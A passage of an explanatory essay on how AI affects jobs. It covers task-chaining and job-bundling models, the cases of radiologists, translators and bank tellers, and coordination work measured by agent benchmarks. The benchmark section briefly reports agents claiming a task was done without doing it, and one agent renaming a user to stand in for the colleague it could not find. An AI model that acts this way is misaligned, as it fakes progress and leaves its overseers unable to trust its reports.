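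In the simulation, office workers who were best at processing information left their occupations and lost pay. Colleagues who were better at dealing with customers or coordinating work stayed and earned more. People who moved into these occupations from elsewhere gained the most, because the automated tasks had previously kept them out. So average pay in an occupation can rise while many of the people who used to work in it earn less.

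These are projections. The 2025 version holds the price of each occupation's output fixed to isolate the effect of changing tasks, so it can't show how many jobs would disappear if the market for that output became saturated. Freund and Mann have also developed a general-equilibrium version, in which prices can respond.

### AI can take over steps that people do better

So far, the worker has kept the tasks at which she has the greatest advantage. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows why a firm might give some of those to AI too. It treats work as a sequence of steps. When AI does a single step, a person must check the result and ask for another attempt if it is wrong, but when AI does several adjacent steps, the person checks only the final result.

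One of their examples has three steps. The time for AI includes checking and repeated attempts.

| Step | Time if a person does it | Checking time per AI attempt | Chance that AI succeeds | Expected time if AI does this step alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step is assigned separately, the worker does the first two and AI does the third, for a total time of 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4 units. If AI does all three in a chain, it succeeds in 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.90, or about 26%, of attempts. The worker needs about 3.9 attempts on average and spends 4 units of time checking each one, so the total is 15.6. AI takes over step 2 even though the worker does it in about half the time, because leaving it to the worker would break the chain and require another check.

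Success rates multiply in a chain, as qualities do in the O-ring model. But while poor work on one task permanently lowers the value of the output in the O-ring model, the worker in a chain can reject a failed attempt and have AI try again, so a failure uses only her checking time. Demirer and colleagues assume that further attempts cost nothing and that checking a long chain takes no longer than checking its last step. If the worker had to search the finished output for earlier mistakes and this took 10 units instead of 4, the chain would take about 39 units and lose its advantage.

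The order of the steps also matters. In another example, a workflow has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. When they alternate, the cheapest plan is for people to do all four, at a cost of 28. When the two steps that AI does fairly well are adjacent, AI does both and the cost falls to about 24. A simple exposure score would be the same for both workflows because they contain the same steps.

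Demirer and colleagues looked for chains in O*NET tasks, which a language model had put into a likely order, and in 13,482 steps from business processes, whose order practitioners had recorded. In both datasets, AI use clustered in neighbouring steps more than chance would explain. Among similar steps, those whose neighbours involved AI were more likely to involve it too, and workflows whose exposed steps were scattered used less AI.

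This supports the idea that neighbouring steps affect each other, but the evidence for unsupervised chains is weaker. The records of AI use don't reliably separate work that a person checked from work that AI did alone, so Demirer and colleagues counted both as AI use. The business processes also matched the AI data only loosely, and only 4% of the steps were marked as done with AI.

### Firms can redraw the job

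Over a longer period, firms can change which tasks belong to which job. Demirer and colleagues compare the costs of broad and narrow jobs. A broad job needs a worker with many skills, whom the firm pays at a high rate even when she does simple work. Narrow jobs avoid this but require handovers between workers. The researchers calculate a job's cost as the total skill it requires multiplied by the total time it takes, including any handover to the next worker.

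In one example, three tasks need skill levels of 3, 1 and 2 and take 1, 2 and 2 units of time. Handing the work over takes another 3 units after the first task and half a unit after the second. Three separate jobs cost 18.5, while combining the first two tasks lowers the total to 18, so the firm combines them. If AI reduces the skill needed for the first task from 3 to 1 and nothing else changes, three separate jobs cost 10.5 and the combined version costs 11, so the firm splits the combined job.

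AI can also make jobs broader, because a task that needs less skill or time is cheaper to add to someone else's job. Demirer and colleagues therefore make no general prediction about whether jobs will become broader or narrower.

*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) models jobs in which the wage depends on the task that requires the most expertise, and anyone who takes over work from someone else must spend time working out what has already been done. In this model, automation splits a job when the machine has standardised interfaces, because other people can then easily use its output. It can widen some jobs when running the machine requires knowledge that the worker already has. AI can also change job boundaries without automating any task, just by making handovers easier.

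Gans also finds that what protects a top job may not protect the less expert role beneath it. Suppose a senior support specialist diagnoses faults, and a junior analyst gathers the account records she needs. The company puts up with the handover because the junior's time is cheaper. If AI gathers the records instead, the specialist keeps her job and may become more productive, but the junior's role disappears. Researchers who followed only the specialist would miss that loss and conclude that automation had helped the worker.

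### Which assumptions drive the disagreement?

Whether the worker stays depends heavily on whether extra time improves her remaining work. In the three-task example, doubling the hours on a task doubles its quality. If quality grows only with the square root of the hours, the limits for using one, two and three machines become 0.67, 0.87 and 1.73. If extra time doesn't improve quality at all, all three limits are 1, and any machine slightly better than the worker replaces her completely. Imas's consultant might do better work with extra hours, but an analyst who already answers a billing question correctly can't improve the answer much by spending longer on it.

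*The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) reports that most models also let workers move their time between tasks without cost, and found only one earlier model that made such moves possible but costly. Hampole and colleagues found that employment held up better where exposure was concentrated in a few tasks. This is indirect evidence that workers do shift their effort, but it doesn't show how much better they then do the remaining work. Gans wants researchers to measure this by recording how workers spend their time before and after a firm adopts AI, and how well they do the tasks they keep.

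Another assumption is that the tasks depend on each other strongly enough to obstruct automation. The history of AT&T, the largest firm in the United States for most of the twentieth century, suggests that they can. Telephone operators once made up more than half of its workforce. Inventors had developed mechanical call switching in the 1880s, but AT&T began to automate only in the late 1910s and took decades to finish. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute much of the delay to links between switching and almost everything else the company did. These links slowed automation but didn't prevent it, as AT&T began only after adapting both its organisation and the technology.

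The models also differ in whether firms can change which tasks make up a job. Autor and Thompson, like Freund and Mann, take these bundles of tasks as given and don't model why they exist. That is reasonable over a short period, when a company has already hired people for particular jobs, but less so over several years, when Gans expects firms to reorganise, as do Demirer and colleagues. Gans warns in an earlier version of his paper that holding the old bundle fixed in a study can even make a wage gain look like a loss, or the reverse.

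There is little direct evidence on how AI changes which tasks are bundled together. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) studied job postings on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. The researchers work for Upwork and OpenAI. Postings that involved AI contained 3.35 tasks on average, compared with 3.19 for the rest. The combinations of tasks differed more. Pairs that clients had rarely requested together before generative AI made up 8.4% of pairs in AI-related postings and 2.4% in the others.

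Freelancers hired on hourly contracts for AI-related projects also worked about 41% more hours in the first 90 days than those on comparable projects, although the posted hourly rates were only about 1.5% higher. AI may have led clients to attempt larger projects, or clients with larger projects may be more likely to ask for AI skills. Over two years, postings for content writing fell at more than twice the rate of all postings. A freelance article is not part of a larger job, so a client can replace the writer without reorganising anyone else's work. Employees' tasks are usually harder to separate, so the Upwork results may be weak evidence about employees.

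*The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), a study of 750 million Chinese job advertisements, found that technical tasks increasingly appear alongside coordination, documentation and compliance. This may mean that jobs are getting broader, but the study cautions that employers may only be adding standard phrases to their advertisements.

The best available evidence for the loss of junior roles is the employment gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found among young workers in occupations exposed to AI, but not among experienced ones. Gans's model would produce this pattern if AI took over work that firms used to give to juniors. But payroll records don't show who did which task, so they can't establish that seniors now do that work with AI.

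## What happened to radiologists, translators and bank tellers?

Machines have done part of the work of radiologists, translators and bank tellers for years, so these occupations are a partial test of the economic models. People who expect most jobs to survive AI often cite radiologists or tellers, who have fared better than translators. Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, for example, describes AI and jobs as "still in an ATM phase", a reference to automated teller machines.

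### How much must demand grow?

If each worker produces *k* times as much, an employer needs only 1/*k* as many workers for the same output. If demand also grows by a factor of *g*, employment changes by a factor of *g* ÷ *k*, so it stays the same only if demand grows as much as output per worker.

When a machine removes a share *s* of the labour needed for each unit of output, *k* = 1 ÷ (1 − *s*). Removing half the labour makes *k* equal to 2, and removing 98% makes it 50.

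During the 19th century, power looms automated 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, according to Bessen's *Toil and Technology* (2015). Cloth output therefore had to grow about 50-fold to keep the same number of weavers busy. Bessen reports that factory weaving jobs increased, because cheaper cloth sold in much larger quantities, and that weavers' wages rose sharply compared with other workers'. His job count leaves out people who had woven at home.

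If AI did all the invented support analyst's exposed tasks, it would remove 29 of her 40 hours, and by the same arithmetic *k* would be about 3.6. Her company would need 3.6 times as many customer problems to keep six analysts. Better software might well reduce the number of problems instead.

### Radiologists

Radiologists are doctors who interpret medical scans. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now" (Mousa, *AI isn't replacing radiologists*). He expected computers to replace them within five years, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology*.

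Developers did produce the software. GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026) reports that, of 1,430 records of AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) by the end of 2025, 1,094 came from the agency's radiology panel. Authorisation doesn't show that a device is used, but roughly half of US radiologists now use AI in some way, according to AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*.

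Hospitals still want more radiologists. In 2025, US training programmes in diagnostic radiology offered a record 1,208 positions, 4% more than the year before, and vacancy rates were at an all-time high. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, over 48% more than in 2015, apparently not adjusted for inflation. Smithsonian magazine reports that the number of radiologists is growing steadily. In July 2026, Luis Garicano still counted radiology among the best-paid medical specialties and those hiring at record levels (Markus' Academy, *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs*, 2026).

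One reason is that most of the software does very little of the job. A typical model looks for one condition in one type of scan, such as nodules in a chest CT. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of the models but only a minority of scans. A model's accuracy can also drop by up to 20 percentage points on scans from another hospital, where the equipment or patients may differ.

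Good test results had misled hospitals before. In trials in the 1990s, radiologists found more breast cancers with early detection software, and by 2010 US clinicians were using it for about 74% of mammograms. But researchers who examined 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics found that the seven clinics using the software did 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer. Mousa suggests that doctors rely on such tools too much in daily practice, for example by treating a scan with no computer warnings as clean.

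Reading scans is also only part of a hospital radiologist's work. A 2012 study of staff radiologists at three hospitals found that it took 36% of their time. They spent the rest on work such as supervising examinations, discussing results with other doctors and teaching. If AI did all the reading and nothing else changed, *k* would be about 1.56, so demand would have to grow by 56% to keep every radiologist employed.

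The 36% may not be typical of other radiologists. A reader commented under Mousa's article that many now work entirely remotely and do little except read scans. For a radiologist who spends 90% of her time reading, *k* would be 10. The remote job is therefore much easier to automate than the hospital job, although both belong to the same occupation.

In the past, demand for scans has grown quickly when radiologists could read them faster. In the early 2000s, hospitals replaced film with digital images. Within a year of the change, radiologists at Vancouver General Hospital were 27% more productive with ordinary X-rays and 98% more productive with CT scans. In the United States, scans per 1,000 insured patients rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. That growth would more than offset the X-ray gain but not the CT gain, though CT use may have grown faster than the average. According to Mousa, no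 radiologists lost their jobs because of the change.

Demand now exceeds what radiologists can handle. Aidoc (2026), which sells radiology AI and so has a commercial interest in this claim, cites a study in which the time to interpret outpatient scans more than doubled between 2014 and 2023. As long as there is a backlog, radiologists can spend any time AI saves them on clearing it, so hospitals have little reason to cut staff.

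Regulation also protects radiologists' jobs. The FDA requires a doctor to read the scan and sign the report when a tool only assists. A tool that works alone must meet a much higher standard, including rejecting any scan it isn't equipped to interpret. Many malpractice insurers cover only interpretations that a doctor has reviewed. Payment rules have mostly encouraged hospitals to add software to the doctor's work. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, once paid radiologists $7 extra for each screening mammogram they read with detection software, but ended the extra payment in 2018. It now has hospital payment codes for AI analysis of lung nodules and calcium in the heart's arteries, according to *Qure.ai Adds Two FDA Clearances* (2026), a company announcement.

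Hospital executives disagree about how much these rules matter. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, claimed that AI could already replace a great many radiologists if regulations allowed it. Rad AI's *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI* reports that David Lubarsky, who runs another hospital network and appeared on the same panel, later made the narrower claim that AI is right 99.97% of the time for low-risk patients whose scans are essentially negative.

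That figure doesn't show that AI could safely read scans alone, because nobody knows beforehand which scans are negative. If 5 of 1,000 patients have cancer, software that calls every scan normal will be right about the 995 healthy patients but miss all 5 cancers. A hospital needs to know what share of the scans the software calls normal are actually abnormal.

European regulators have begun to let AI report some scans alone. According to *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026), Vara received certification in September 2026 for software that reports normal breast-screening scans in 32 European countries without a radiologist's direct review. Most screening scans are normal, so such software could take over much of the reading even if doctors kept every difficult case. Certification only permits clinics to use the software, and they may be slow to adopt it.

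The software is also becoming less narrow. In the same month, the FDA cleared a chest X-ray tool that detects several kinds of abnormality (Hall, 2026, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*). It is based on a foundation model, which developers train on a large body of data and can adapt to many tasks. Aidoc is developing software that drafts chest X-ray reports, and in June 2026 the FDA gave the software a designation intended to speed up its development. A clinician would still have to approve each report.

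### Translators

Translators increasingly correct first drafts produced by software, a job known as post-editing, instead of translating from scratch. Eloundou and colleagues' human raters gave interpreters and translators the highest direct exposure of any occupation, but the US government had projected that the occupation would grow from 68,200 jobs in 2016 to 80,300 by 2026, as the language-industry news site Slator reported.

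Interpreters and translators held about 78,300 jobs in 2023, according to Slator, and 73,900 in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators*. The 2025 figure is 8% higher than in 2016, so the head count alone gives little sign of trouble. The bureau projects 2% growth over the next decade and argues that in most cases computers can't yet match human translators.

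The total can mislead because it includes interpreters, who work with speech or sign language, often in hospitals, schools and courts. It also combines employees with freelancers. Self-employed people held about 25,100 jobs (32%) in 2023 and 20,700 (28%) in 2025. The number of employees was about 53,200 in both years, so almost all of the decline was among the self-employed. The exact split is uncertain because the percentages are rounded and the bureau's estimates can change between editions.

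The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* found a longer decline among employed translators, whose share of all US employment is almost 20% below its peak. New freelance translation projects on major online marketplaces fell by almost 50% in the two years after OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

Relative pay has fallen too. In 2016, the median employee in the occupation earned 25% more than the median US worker ($46,120 against $37,040). By 2025, the gap was 18% ($60,170 against $50,980). The Financial Times reports that translators' typical wages are now below the whole-economy average. Its result probably differs because it used a different average for comparison. Neither set of figures includes freelancers.

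Rates for individual assignments have fallen much further. A Czech subtitle translator told the newspaper that one large agency had cut its rate from $5 per minute of video to $1.50 for post-editing. At the new rate, he has to process 3.3 times as much video per hour to earn what he did before. Another translator said agencies in her field had cut per-word rates by about half.

Several translators also said that careful post-editing is harder than translating, because they have to check both texts at once. Many experienced translators refuse to do it, and less skilled people take their place. These interviews can't establish how much the average translator has lost, but they show why the number of translators is a poor measure of displacement, since a freelancer who loses hours or earns half as much for the same week's work still counts as one job.

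The best evidence that machine translation caused some of the damage comes from *Lost in translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025). The paper compares translators' employment across 695 local labour markets in the United States after Google Translate became available as a mobile app in 2010. Use of the software varied widely between these markets, and translators' employment did worse where people used it more.

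A simple comparison could be misleading, since an area might use more machine translation for reasons that also affect its translators. The researchers therefore added an instrumental-variable analysis, which relies on differences in use that should be unrelated to anything else affecting translators' employment. It supported the same conclusion. They also found that better machine translation reduced demand for foreign-language skills in general.

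National figures fit this account. The number of US interpreters and translators rose steeply until around 2010, when growth nearly stopped and their relative pay began to fall. Translation software of that period was far worse than current AI and couldn't do a translator's whole job, but it still reduced demand for new translators.

The case of translators counts against the view that workers are safe as long as AI can't do everything. In the O-ring model, a worker who keeps the last unautomated task can become more valuable as machines improve at the others. Translators kept the task of correcting machine output, but agencies paid them less for it. This may be partly because many clients accept an adequate translation, so a skilled person's corrections are worth little to them.

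Machine translation has made translated text much cheaper and available to far more people, so total demand has grown. But much of that text is produced without a translator. Only demand for output that still needs a person can offset the labour that machines save.

### Bank tellers

Banks began installing cash machines in the 1970s and added them rapidly from the mid-1990s. The machines took over common teller tasks such as dispensing cash and accepting deposits. Yet the number of US tellers rose from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 by 2010, according to the University of Michigan's *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*.

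Bessen explains this partly by growth in the number of branches. Between 1988 and 2004, the number of tellers needed in an average urban branch fell from 20 to 13. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks competed for customers by opening more of them, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%.

With 13 tellers doing the work of 20, *k* is about 1.54, so the number of branches had to grow by 54% to keep all the tellers employed. The number of urban branches grew by only 43%, which implies about 7% fewer tellers in them (1.43 ÷ 1.54 = 0.93). Total teller jobs did not decrease, and the new branches explain most but not all of that.

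Cash machines caused only part of the growth in branches. *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015), a post on the *Conversable Economist* blog, points out that many states relaxed their limits on new branches in the 1980s and 1990s. Banks would probably have opened some of these branches even without cash machines. The looser rules may have saved teller jobs that cash machines would otherwise have cut.

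Bessen also argues that the remaining work became more valuable, as tellers built relationships with customers and helped sell them financial services. This change seems to have been limited. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* still describes the job mainly as processing routine transactions such as cashing checks, and mentions recommending the bank's products as something tellers may also do. Tellers' median pay in 2025 was $43,030, about 16% less than the median for all occupations.

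Bessen published his account in 2015, when the decline had already begun. The government's own forecasts repeatedly underestimated it:

| Year | Teller jobs | Projection made from that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 560,000 | 567,300 by 2020 |
| 2016 | 502,700 | 460,900 by 2026 |
| 2025 | 339,200 | 294,500 by 2035 |

The United States lost 39% of its teller jobs between 2010 and 2025. The 2025 total was about 120,000 below the bureau's projection for 2026.

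Oks (2026) argues in *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* that ATMs made it cheaper to serve customers at a branch, whereas mobile banking gave them less reason to go there. A 2003 law helped make mobile banking possible, according to Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker*, and people can now deposit checks and pay bills by phone. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also attributes the decline in branches to technology and expects mobile deposits to further reduce demand for tellers.

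Phones may not be the only cause of the decline in teller jobs. In 2012 the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected branch growth to slow, partly because some areas already had plenty of banks. It now also expects fewer tellers in each branch, because newer cash machines can issue debit cards and video kiosks let one teller serve customers at several locations, so cash machines may be reducing teller jobs after all. The job totals can't show how much each cause contributed.

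Tellers lost their jobs even though no machine learned to do everything they did. A task that AI can't do protects a job only while customers still want that task done. A phone app doesn't build a relationship with a small-business owner, but a teller at the counter can't either if the owner no longer visits the branch.

### Why did the outcomes differ?

| | Radiologists | Translators | Bank tellers |
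|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand** | Scans increased and backlogs grew | Use of translation grew, but machines supply much of it alone | Branches multiplied until customers moved online |
| **Remaining work** | Final reading, supervision and consultation | Mainly correcting machine output | Routine transactions, complex requests and some sales |
| **Regulation** | A doctor must sign most reports | Most work requires no certification, though many courts require it for interpreters | Looser limits on branches raised demand for a time |

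Demand best explains what happened to bank tellers, since it grew while banks opened more branches and shrank when customers stopped visiting. For translators, which tasks machines took over seems to matter more. Translators lost the expert task of working out how to express meaning in another language and kept a more routine one that less experienced people could do. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) would predict that such a change lowers wages.

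Radiologists may face a similar change. In Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs*, the radiologist Curtis Langlotz points out that even an AI system that is more reliable than radiologists on average makes some mistakes a person wouldn't. A radiologist therefore has to evaluate its decisions. If software drafts the report and a doctor corrects it, the work starts to resemble post-editing. But a hospital can't give the corrections to someone who is paid less and has no medical licence, so radiologists' current pay doesn't show what their checking would be worth in an open market.

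Of the three jobs, translation is the most like ordinary remote work. Translators receive and deliver their work electronically, and most need no licence. A support analyst's job is more like theirs than like a radiologist's or a bank teller's. But translators' experience, like that of freelancers on Upwork, may overstate the risk to employees whose work depends heavily on their colleagues.

### How much do the older tools prove?

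The two reassuring cases involve only modest automation. Cash machines removed about 35% of the teller labour in an average urban branch. Reading scans takes about 36% of a hospital radiologist's time, and AI does only some of it. To keep the number of jobs the same, demand had to grow by about half for tellers, and would have to grow by about as much for radiologists if AI did all the reading. If AI removed 90% of the labour, demand would have to grow tenfold, and if it removed 99%, a hundredfold.

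Demand can occasionally grow enormously, as it did for cloth, because people wanted far more than they could afford. Every loom still needed some human attention, so the extra demand created work for people. If AI can also do the remaining tasks, extra demand creates more work only for AI. Twice as many scans would then require more computing power but not more radiologists.

Bessen and Mousa both qualify their conclusions, though people who cite them often overlook this. Bessen's 2015 argument relied partly on the view that computers would not soon be able to guide patients through difficult choices or inspire customers' confidence. Mousa presents radiology as a model for the first years after AI does well on an occupation's tests, and accepts that much more capable AI could change the outcome. Regulation, insurance and differences between workplaces could also delay the adoption of more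 capable systems, so radiology is better evidence of how fast adoption happens than of how far it will eventually go.

The closest example of AI taking over the remaining task also comes from translation. The Financial Times reports that more companies are starting to drop post-editing because they are satisfied with unedited machine translations, which leaves the affected translators with no remaining task to spend their saved time on. The report is based on what translators told a journalist and gives no count of the companies.

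## What work do job descriptions leave out?

A freelance translator receives a text and returns a translation. An employee also has to coordinate with other people by clarifying requests, handing over cases and following up with colleagues who haven't replied. In the hypothetical support analyst's week, this coordination work takes up much of the seven unlisted hours.

Task lists tend to miss this work because it rarely produces a separate output. The analyst might ask an engineer a two-minute question in the middle of an investigation, and the only visible output is the finished investigation. Other people also prompt much of the work, so she can't plan it and her manager can't predict how much there will be. People notice it only when it's done badly, such as when a customer gets two contradictory replies, or when support and billing each assume the other has issued a refund.

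*Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) sorts 12,464 O*NET task statements from knowledge-work occupations into 18 kinds of activity. Only 603, or about 5%, are classed as coordination, defined as aligning people, constraints, dependencies or timing around shared work. The 5% is a share of task statements, not of working time. Each statement has a single label, so a task that is mostly analysis but also requires three colleagues' agreement might count only as analysis.

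The same problem affects tests of AI. Hua and colleagues note that benchmarks often use scheduling or task routing as a substitute for coordination. Finding a free hour in two calendars is much easier than getting an engineer to accept that a fault is his to fix. They also note that a benchmark that scores only the final output can't show whether the next person could check it, revise it or continue from it.

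### Articulation work

Sociologists studied this kind of work long before AI agents existed. In *The Articulation of Project Work*, Strauss (1988) called it articulation work, meaning putting tasks and sequences of tasks together so that the overall work progresses. He argued that even a task one person does alone usually needs some interaction before and after to connect it to other tasks.

In one of his examples, nurses have the simple task of helping patients cough and breathe deeply after an operation to prevent infections. Coughing hurts, so the nurse has to choose a time when the pain is not at its worst, which depends partly on what the doctor has prescribed. She also has to explain the exercise before the operation, because the patient may be too heavily medicated to understand it afterwards. If she is busy and forgets, the patient may refuse to cough. The hospital may then need a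 respiratory therapist, whose visits must fit around the pain medication, and the nurse may be late giving the medication because of another patient. A task list would probably include the coughing exercise but not most of the arrangements that make it possible.

Strauss observed that when such work goes to plan, coordination can seem automatic to the people involved, and they may be unable to say how it happens. Disruptions make it visible. Coordination is an official duty for some people, but he thought everyone on a project does some of it. He singled out secretaries on research projects as coordinators whose contribution usually goes unrecognised.

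This work involves more than sending messages. Strauss describes people persuading, teaching and negotiating with each other to get money, staff and agreement about who does what, and sometimes manipulating or coercing each other. An AI agent that could read every message in a company would know more about these negotiations than most employees do, but it would still have to get people to cooperate.

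Schmidt and Bannon brought the idea into research on workplace software in 1992. According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Taking CSCW seriously*, they argued that people cooperate because nobody knows or can do everything. Cooperation makes larger tasks possible, but it makes people depend on each other, and managing that dependence is extra work.

They also warned against building software that follows an organisation's written procedures too closely. In their view, procedures are "heuristic and vague statements to be interpreted", and employees must work out what each one means in a given case. Departments may also use the same word differently. At the invoicing company, for example, engineers might call a case closed once they have corrected the code, while support closes it only when the customer can send invoices again. Someone has to notice the difference before telling the customer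 the problem is solved.

### What happens when employees follow only the rules?

Employees sometimes use the gap between their written duties and the work they actually do as a bargaining tool. In a work-to-rule, they keep working but do only what their contracts and procedures require, which can slow an organisation down without a strike.

If the analyst worked to rule, doing only the ten tasks in her job description, investigations would stall because nobody had asked the engineer which fault a customer had, and corrections would sit in billing because nobody had followed up. Dropping her seven hours of unlisted work would let her spend all 40 hours on the listed tasks, 21% more than the usual 33, and that would benefit her employer if the description were complete. An AI that did only the ten listed tasks could leave the company with much the same stalled work permanently.

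A work-to-rule is better evidence that unwritten work matters than it is of how much coordination is worth. Employees in a dispute may also refuse voluntary overtime, or carry out in full the slow checks that managers normally let them shorten. They have a reason to interpret each rule to cause the most delay. The lost output therefore reflects these choices as well as the missing coordination.

### Can AI agents work with colleagues?

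*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song et al., 2024), one of the first large tests of this, gave AI agents 175 tasks at a simulated software start-up, in areas such as software engineering, project management, finance and human resources. The agents had a browser, a code editor and the company's internal websites, including a chat system. Other language models played the colleagues, each with a name, a role and responsibilities. The agents could get some of the information they needed only by asking the right colleague. In one finance task, the agent had to contact the finance director to resolve ambiguous questions.

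*TheMCPCompany* (2025), a later benchmark built on the same simulated firm, describes the original benchmark as closer to real-world applications than others. Each task in the original has several checkpoints worth points, and some of them test whether the agent contacted a colleague or shared its results. Half of the partial-credit score depends on the share of points earned, and the agent gets the other half only if it finishes the whole task. An agent that earns four of five points scores 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, while one that earns all five scores 1.

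With the first version of the agent software, the best model completed 24.0% of the tasks. Xu and colleagues later added newer models, and the best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3%. Its score with partial credit was 39.3%, at an average cost of more than $4 per task. Most models struggled with tasks that used the chat system. They also did worse on administrative and financial tasks than on software engineering, even though many people would find the engineering harder. The researchers attribute this partly to AI development's focus on coding and partly to the lack of public training data from offices.

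Some of the failures involved coordination. One agent asked a colleague whom it should introduce itself to next, and he named someone on the frontend team. The agent treated the task as finished without contacting her. Another agent couldn't find the person it needed to question, so it changed a different user's name to that person's name.

These results are now out of date. On a different test of workplace agents, *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) reports that the best agent completed 43% of 690 tasks in 2024 and 97.7% in 2026. Not all of the increase came from newer models, since GPT-4o, released in 2024, completed 69.0% in the newer results. Harmful side effects, such as emailing the wrong person, have also become less common, occurring in 13.0% of tasks with GPT-5 and 2.5% with Claude Opus 4.8. At the lower rate, an agent that handled 40 such tasks a day would cause about one harmful side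 effect a day.

High WorkBench scores don't show how well current models would handle the conversations in TheAgentCompany. Even a perfect score on TheAgentCompany would leave much of the analyst's coordination untested. Xu and colleagues wrote most of the instructions clearly enough that a person wouldn't need to ask the requester for clarification. Real requests are often vaguer, and real colleagues have their own deadlines. The researchers also had no human scores for comparison, and they caution against using the results to judge whether AI could fully automate any particular job.

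### Do agents know when to ask for help?

An employee who receives an unclear request has to notice that something is missing and decide whether it is worth interrupting somebody. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests this with software-engineering and database tasks. Each task contains three to five blockers, which are gaps in the information the agent needs, and each blocker requires a separate question. The agent discovers them as it works, so it can't ask about them all at the start.

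The benchmark's measure, Ask-F1, combines recall, the share of blockers that the agent's questions resolve, with precision, the share of its questions that were needed. An F1 score is normally calculated as:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has four blockers. An agent that asks 20 questions and resolves all four has 100% recall but only 20% precision, so it scores 33%. An agent that asks three useful questions and misses the fourth blocker has 100% precision and 75% recall, so it scores 86%. The measure therefore penalises an agent that asks too many questions as well as one that guesses instead of asking.

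After further training with this measure as a reward, the agents found more of the blockers, asked fewer needless questions and completed more tasks. Developers can therefore train away at least some of the poor judgement about when to ask. The test is still simpler than office work, where the analyst must also work out who has the answer and what to do if that person doesn't reply.

Whether an agent asks for clarification may also depend on its harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. *AM-Bench* (2026) compares models and harnesses on existing tasks rewritten to leave information out. Another model searches the record of each attempt for requests for clarification. An employer whose agent never asks questions might therefore fix the problem by changing the harness instead of waiting for a better model.

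### Would a single AI system need less coordination?

Much coordination exists only because people divide work among themselves. If one AI system did all the work, some of the analyst's unlisted tasks might disappear, and the AI would not need to be good at them.

A standard economic model gives this argument some support. Becker and Murphy (1992), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, asked what limits specialisation. In their model, a team of *n* people divides a fixed set of tasks equally, so a larger team means that each person specialises more. Net output per person is:

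y = B(H, n) − C(n)

*B* is what each person produces before coordination costs, *H* is general knowledge and *C* is the coordination cost per person. Members of a larger team can specialize in narrower tasks and get better at them, so *B* rises with team size, *n*. But *C* rises too, because larger teams have more misunderstandings and conflicts of interest. The best team size is the one beyond which another member would add more to *C* than to *B*.

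The table uses invented numbers, with *B* = 10√*n* and *C* = 2(*n* − 1).

| People in the team | Output per person before coordination | Coordination cost per person | Net output per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 17.3 | 4 | 13.3 |
| 6 | 24.5 | 10 | 14.5 |
| 9 | 30.0 | 16 | 14.0 |

Six is the best team size here, even though coordination uses up about 41% of what each person produces. An AI system that did every task as well as the team's specialists would not need to divide the work, so it would produce 24.5 units, compared with 14.5 for each person in the team. Becker and Murphy show that one-member teams are efficient whenever specialisation brings no benefit and the output lost to coordination rises with team size.

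They also argue that specialisation has increased because knowledge has grown. Perhaps at most 15% of physicians were specialists in the 19th century, compared with more than 75% of US physicians when they wrote. An AI system that could hold the knowledge of many specialists would remove one of the main reasons for dividing the work.

There is a little evidence that dividing work can create handover problems for AI agents too. When Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a single agent completed 8.6% of the tasks, while a system that divided the work among several agents completed 4.0%. In the second system, the main agent delegated web browsing to another agent, which often ran out of steps. When the main agent tried again with a new plan, the browsing agent often failed to resume where it had stopped. But the two systems differed in other ways, such as how they viewed web pages, so coordination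 may not explain the whole gap.

An AI removes more coordination work when it takes over more of the connected jobs. Suppose the analyst spends three of her seven unlisted hours with the other analysts, sharing out cases and training newcomers, and four with engineering, billing and her manager. If one AI system replaces all six analysts, the three hours largely disappear, but the four remain. If it replaces only her, it has to do all seven hours of work, because her five colleagues still need to share cases with it. A drop-in worker therefore needs more skill at coordination than a system that runs the whole department. Firms built around AI from the start might avoid even more of this work.

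Some coordination would remain even then, because customers and suppliers have information and interests of their own. Becker and Murphy use paediatricians to illustrate how a generalist can reduce coordination. Parents often don't know what is wrong with their child, so they would have to visit several doctors if each treated only one disease. Similarly, the invoicing company's customers often can't tell whether a wrong total comes from the software or from their account. An AI that could diagnose both kinds of fault would save them a referral. But if only engineers are allowed to change the software, the AI would still have to persuade one of them to fix this fault before the others in the queue.

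## Can an AI system learn a job the way a new employee does?

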